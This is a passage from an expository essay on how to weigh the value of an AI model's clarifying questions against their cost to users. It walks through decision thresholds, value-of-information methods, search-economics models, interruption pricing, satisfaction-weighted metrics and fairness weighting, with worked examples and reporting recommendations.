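expected utility of doing nothing = p · u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(nothing, unwanted)

Setting the two equal gives the probability above which LookOut should act:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

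The harm is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and the benefit is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). The threshold is 50% if an unwanted appointment does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much harm.

A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is slightly worse than doing the right thing immediately. With invented utilities, the three options might look like this:

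| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p), which gives p = 17%. Asking and acting are equally good at p = 83%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 17%, ask between 17% and 83%, and act above 83%.

These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the user is concentrating and the penalty for asking a question is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the two thresholds meet at 50% and there is no longer any range in which asking is best. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action also does more harm to someone who is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers that threshold. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds. Horvitz reports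 no test of whether the rule made people better off.

When someone has already requested something, doing nothing is rarely sensible, so the only threshold that matters is the upper one, above which the assistant is confident enough to act on its best guess instead of asking. This threshold should depend on the stakes. A fixed requirement of 80% confidence could be too high for a list of hotels and too low for a non-refundable booking.

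### The net value of a question

Thresholds become unwieldy when a request has many possible meanings and the assistant could ask many different questions. In the method of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the agent instead calculates a net value for each question:

net value = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now − c

Here c is the cost of one question. To get the first term, the agent finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the results, each weighted by the answer's probability. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs, and repeats the calculation until no question is worth more than it costs. A language model supplies the probabilities and simulates the answers.

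If c is zero, an agent with accurate probabilities never expects to lose by asking, because it can always ignore the answer. This is another reason tests that don't penalise questions tend to favour asking.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In two guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, worth 10. In the others, it predicted which of three flights a user would choose, or bought a product after the researchers had removed details from the request. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined:

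| Cost per question | Net-value method | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | asked until confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | asked until confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | asked until confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | never asked |

The scores seem to be totals over about 11 games, because the agent that always asked five questions lost 55 points for each unit of cost.

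Dong and colleagues say that the method matches or exceeds the best alternatives across these costs, but it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest. Picking the best alternative after seeing the results gives the alternatives an advantage. Never asking needs no tuning, though, and an agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't expect to do worse than if it never asked. This agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

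The costs are also arbitrary. At 0.05 per question, a correct diagnosis is worth 200 questions, and nobody checked whether users would agree. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cost is a simplification and say the rule would also work with a more realistic one. A fixed cost is the same for the tenth question as for the first, and the same for a busy person as for one who is waiting. It also leaves out the delay to other agents when several share one person.

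### When the user can correct the assistant

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also weighs a question's benefit against its cost, but it takes into account that the agent can learn from a correction after acting:

value of asking = expected reward after the answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = expected reward now + expected reward from trying again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

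If corrections take little effort, acting immediately can be better than asking, even when the agent is unsure. Users whose meaning it guessed correctly don't have to answer anything, and the others can say what was wrong.

In the question-answering test, a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the results with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
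|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Asking until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |

When users could correct REVOIR's answers, it asked about half as many questions. The total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.57 to 3.85 with the largest budget but rose from 1.94 to 2.24 with the smallest, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' conclusion that the total fell does not hold for every budget.

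The evaluation of REVOIR accounts for effort by subtracting a fixed amount, α, from the answer score for every question or correction. When the first answer was final, REVOIR outperformed the other methods for most values of α above 0.008. But direct answers scored 0.495 without any questions, so once α exceeds about 0.022, answering directly beats every REVOIR setting in the published table. Someone who thinks a question is worth answering only if it adds more than about two points out of 100 would prefer the direct answers.

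REVOIR's own penalty for conversation is based on word counts. With the smallest budget, the assistant's messages carry no penalty up to 100 words and the user's carry none up to 50, so ten short questions in separate messages can go unpenalized. In the simulated cooking test, the penalty was 0.0005 per question, so 100 questions counted as much as 5 percentage points of satisfied preferences. With that low penalty and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

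Even when a mistake is easy to correct, people have to notice it first. In a pilot study, people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. According to the researchers, six of these looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users would probably leave some of these mistakes uncorrected, which makes asking first more valuable than it appears in the simulation.

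### Questions and searches as competing uses of time

A search engine can ask what someone means, or the person can simply search again. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, describe this trade-off with a model of a person who runs Q searches, answers F questions before each one and looks at A results each time:

gain = Q^(α + γF) · A^β

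cost = Q · (cost of a search + F · cost of a question + A · cost of a result)

In this model, α and β describe how much more the person gains from extra searches and extra results, and γ describes how much each question improves a search. The person wants to reach a certain gain at the lowest cost.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, γ is 0.1 and the person needs a gain of 4. They spend 10 seconds writing each search and 5 seconds on each of five results. Without questions, they need an average of 6.1 searches and 213 seconds. With two 10-second questions before each search, they need 3.6 searches and 200 seconds. If each question takes 20 seconds, two questions per search raise the total to 273 seconds, and even one takes more time than it saves. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) reports a similar result from simulations that used times from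 a user study. In one arrangement, doubling the time feedback took eventually made it worse than no feedback.

Azzopardi and colleagues conclude that the more a question improves the search, the fewer questions the system needs to ask. In this example, the best number of questions rises and then falls as γ increases. With 10-second questions, the best number per search is zero when γ is 0.05, two when it is 0.1, three when it is 0.2, and one when it is 2. An assistant could therefore be right to ask few or no questions either because they barely help or because each one helps a lot.

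Azzopardi and colleagues also model a system that shows results before asking questions. The person has to look at more results after every answer, so late questions add a lot of time when results are slow to read. Both models describe an average over many sessions, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit of a question varies. Many questions may therefore waste time even if questions save time on average.

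### Putting a price on a question

Time is the simplest measure of a question's burden, though it leaves out annoyance. An evaluator can add the answering time from the ledger to the time lost on other work and, if the decision is about money, multiply the total by a wage. At $30 an hour, a 20-second question costs about 17 cents.

Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, had people say how much they would pay to avoid being disturbed. People watched a video of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They could then give a dollar value for avoiding each kind of interruption in each state. Software used their computer activity, their calendar, and sound and images from the office to estimate the probability of each state:

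expected cost of an interruption = sum over states of (probability of the state × price in that state)

Suppose someone would pay $0.10 to avoid an alert in the low-cost state, $0.50 in the medium-cost state and $2 in the high-cost state, and the probabilities of these states are 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected cost of an alert is $0.60, two thirds of which comes from the high-cost state. *Bayesphone* describes the same approach for phone calls.

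People may exaggerate how much they would pay to avoid a question when they don't actually have to pay. People with more money can also name higher prices, so averaging the prices gives their interruptions more weight. An evaluator could reduce both problems by giving everyone the same bonus and letting them spend part of it to avoid questions.

A choice experiment estimates the price without asking for one. The evaluator shows people pairs of assistants that differ in the number of questions, the time until the result and the risk of a mistake, and asks which they would use. A standard model of such choices is:

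probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

Suppose the choices imply that each extra minute lowers U by 0.4 and each extra question lowers it by 0.2. An extra question is then as unwelcome as 30 extra seconds. If assistant A takes one minute less than B but asks one more question, U(A) − U(B) is 0.2, and about 55% of people would choose A. The evaluator must tell participants whether the stated time includes answering. If it does, the 30 seconds measure the annoyance beyond the answering time, and the evaluator should add the answering time to them. If it doesn't, the 30 seconds may already include the answering time, and adding it would count it twice.

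People may choose differently when they have to live with the choice, so participants should use one of the assistants they pick. The trade-off they accept between better results and more questions may also change with practice or with the stakes, so an experiment on restaurant bookings shouldn't determine how often a medical assistant asks questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a traveller wants a trip plan for Portland, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance they mean Oregon and a 30% chance they mean Maine. The right plan saves the traveller 20 minutes, while the wrong one wastes 10.

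acting now = 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 minutes

acting after a perfect answer = 20 minutes

value of the answer = 20 − 11 = 9 minutes

If the traveller can fix a wrong guess in one minute, a wrong guess still saves 19 minutes, so acting immediately saves an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 19 = 19.7 minutes. Knowing the answer would save another 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. If the question takes 20 seconds to answer, it takes more time than it saves on average.

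People sometimes give wrong answers too. Few travellers would pick the wrong city, but if 12% did, the answer would be worth 5.4 minutes instead of 9 when mistakes can't be fixed. Answers that were right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because the assistant's guesses are right just as often.

Questions may also affect how well people check the plan. Suppose 10% of plans hide another error, such as a museum that is closed that day, and accepting it costs the traveller 60 minutes. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 39% of faulty answers without questions and 52% with them. If travellers behave in the same way, the questions add an expected loss of:

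0.10 × (0.52 − 0.39) × 60 = 0.78 minutes

That is about 47 seconds, compared with the 26 seconds per answer that people in the experiment saved on checking. The table combines these figures under different assumptions, with all values in seconds per request.

| Assumptions | Value of the answer | Answering and interruption | Checking time saved | Loss from extra missed errors | Net effect of asking |
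|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong guess can't be fixed | 540 | −20 | 26 | −47 | +499 |
| A wrong guess takes one minute to fix | 18 | −20 | 26 | −47 | −23 |
| One minute to fix, but one wrong guess in ten goes unnoticed | 70 | −20 | 26 | −47 | +29 |
| One minute to fix, with hidden errors in only 2% of plans | 18 | −20 | 26 | −9 | +15 |
| One minute to fix, and questions cut hidden errors from 10% to 7.5% | 18 | −20 | 26 | 0 | +24 |
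| One minute to fix, and the question disrupts other work for a minute | 18 | −80 | 26 | −47 | −83 |

When a wrong guess can't be fixed, the case for asking hardly depends on the other assumptions. If it can be fixed in a minute, even small drawbacks matter, and asking saves time only if fewer than about 5% of plans hide a serious error.

If each participant's two decisions are moderately correlated (0.3), the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point increase in acceptance runs from about 1 to 25 points. The added loss could then range from about 5 to 90 seconds, enough to change the sign of the results in the second and third rows.

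### Weights learned from satisfaction

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to combine measures without setting a price for each one. Their formula, designed for spoken dialogue systems, is:

performance = α · N(task success) − sum of wᵢ · N(costᵢ)

N converts each measure to the number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and counts can be combined in one formula. The costs can include the length of the conversation or the number of repairs, which are utterances spent clearing up a misunderstanding. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

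Task success is κ, the share of details the user and the system conveyed correctly, adjusted for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they conveyed 79.5% of the details correctly and would have got 7.9% right by chance, κ is 0.78.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train timetable systems. One checks details with separate yes-or-no questions, while the other builds the check into its next question, for example by asking when the user wants to leave Turin.

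| | Checks separately | Checks within the next question |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The less successful system therefore gets the higher score, though the difference isn't statistically significant (p < 0.07). That ranking may be reasonable if people are casually comparing trains, but not if a mistake means buying the wrong ticket.

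Weights based on satisfaction ratings also leave out harms that the ratings don't reflect. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ratings rose even as people accepted more faulty answers, so a formula fitted to those ratings could reward the questions without penalizing the missed errors.

The weights may not suit another task either. Walker and colleagues warn against generalizing them without testing them on several tasks and systems. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to conversations between librarians and readers. Success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. Including how often the speakers spoke at the same time while discussing something other than the task helped somewhat, presumably because this reflected rapport.

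Other models predict satisfaction better. *Exploring the economics of conversational search sessions* reports an average error of 0.5 points on a five-point scale for both satisfaction and task success. But even with a perfect prediction of satisfaction, the evaluator would still have to decide how much satisfaction matters compared with a missed error.

### Who gains and who pays

In the worked example, nearly everyone saves 26 seconds of checking, while about 13 more people in every 1,000 lose an hour to an error they would otherwise have caught. Averaging the time saved and lost treats these effects as interchangeable.

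A similar problem arises when most people want the same thing. In the model of Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individuals can differ from their group on some points. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the rest:

utility = n − k − number of wrong guesses

Suppose ten users each have six preferences. Nine users are in the majority and one is in the minority, and everyone shares all of their group's tastes. If the assistant asks nothing and assumes the majority's tastes, nine users get 6 points and one gets 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, it can work out the other five preferences, and everyone gets 5. Maximizing the average means not asking, because the minority user would gain 5 points from the question and the other nine would lose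 9 in total.

To give more weight to people who do badly, Park and colleagues use a standard formula:

welfare = average of utility^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As γ rises, low utilities count for more. At γ = 0.5, the welfare of the ten users is about 4.41 without the question and 4.47 with it, so asking becomes the better choice. The choice of γ is a moral judgement, which the formula at least makes explicit.

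In the model, as concern for the worst-off (γ) increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to zero, because each question lowers utility by as much as a correct guess raises it. Someone who has to answer every question gets exactly what they want but ends up with a utility of zero.

Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. They treated each person's top two as favourites and subtracted 0.3 points per question. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. With γ at 5 the best number of questions was nine, and with γ at 10 it was ten.

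This result depends on how the assistant guesses the preferences it hasn't asked about. Because everyone has exactly two favourites among the ten types, an assistant that asked nothing and guessed that nobody liked any of them would be right about eight for every user. Each user would get 8 points, compared with 7 after ten questions, even though the assistant had learned nothing about what they like. The measure should therefore give more weight to identifying a favourite.

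The model also assumes that questions burden everyone equally. Evaluators should instead look at burden and benefit together for each group, because the people who would benefit most from a question may also have the most trouble answering it.

### Reporting the measures separately

A developer needs a single score to train an assistant or to rank hundreds of versions automatically. Separate measures are usually more useful to readers of an evaluation, who may value time and errors differently. If one version gives better results, takes less time and leads people to miss fewer errors, readers can choose it without weighting the measures. Otherwise somebody has to make the trade-off, and a long list of results with no overall judgement leaves it to the reader.

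A reasonable compromise is to report each measure, combine them using stated weights, and give the values at which the decision would change. "Asking saves time if fewer than 5% of plans contain a hidden serious error" is more useful than a score of 0.44, because readers can compare the 5% with their own assistant's error rate. The table lists the minimum to report for each version.

| Topic | What to report | What to add |
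|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | the baseline, the mix of clear and unclear requests, and whether the users were real | how many people dropped out |
| Result | requirements met, or regret | the share of people who did worse after a question |
| Time | seconds spent writing, answering, waiting, checking and correcting | the total and the median |
| Felt effort | mental demand and frustration for the whole exchange | separate results for people who find answering difficult |
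| Interruption | extra time on other work per question | how many people were busy when the question arrived |
| Questions | number per request, and the shares that were needless or skipped | timing and wasted steps in long tasks |
| Error checking | shares of correct and faulty answers accepted | how often answers are faulty in normal use |
| Opinions | satisfaction and trust, as separate ratings | whether people would choose the assistant again |
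| Combined judgement | the weights and where they came from | the values at which the decision would change |

Each figure needs a confidence interval, and the evaluator should carry that uncertainty through to the combined judgement. A chat assistant that replies within seconds rarely interrupts other work, so the evaluator should mark the row for interruptions as irrelevant. A simulated user can't provide the ratings, so the evaluator should mark that row as unmeasured. If either row were left blank, readers could mistake the blank for zero.
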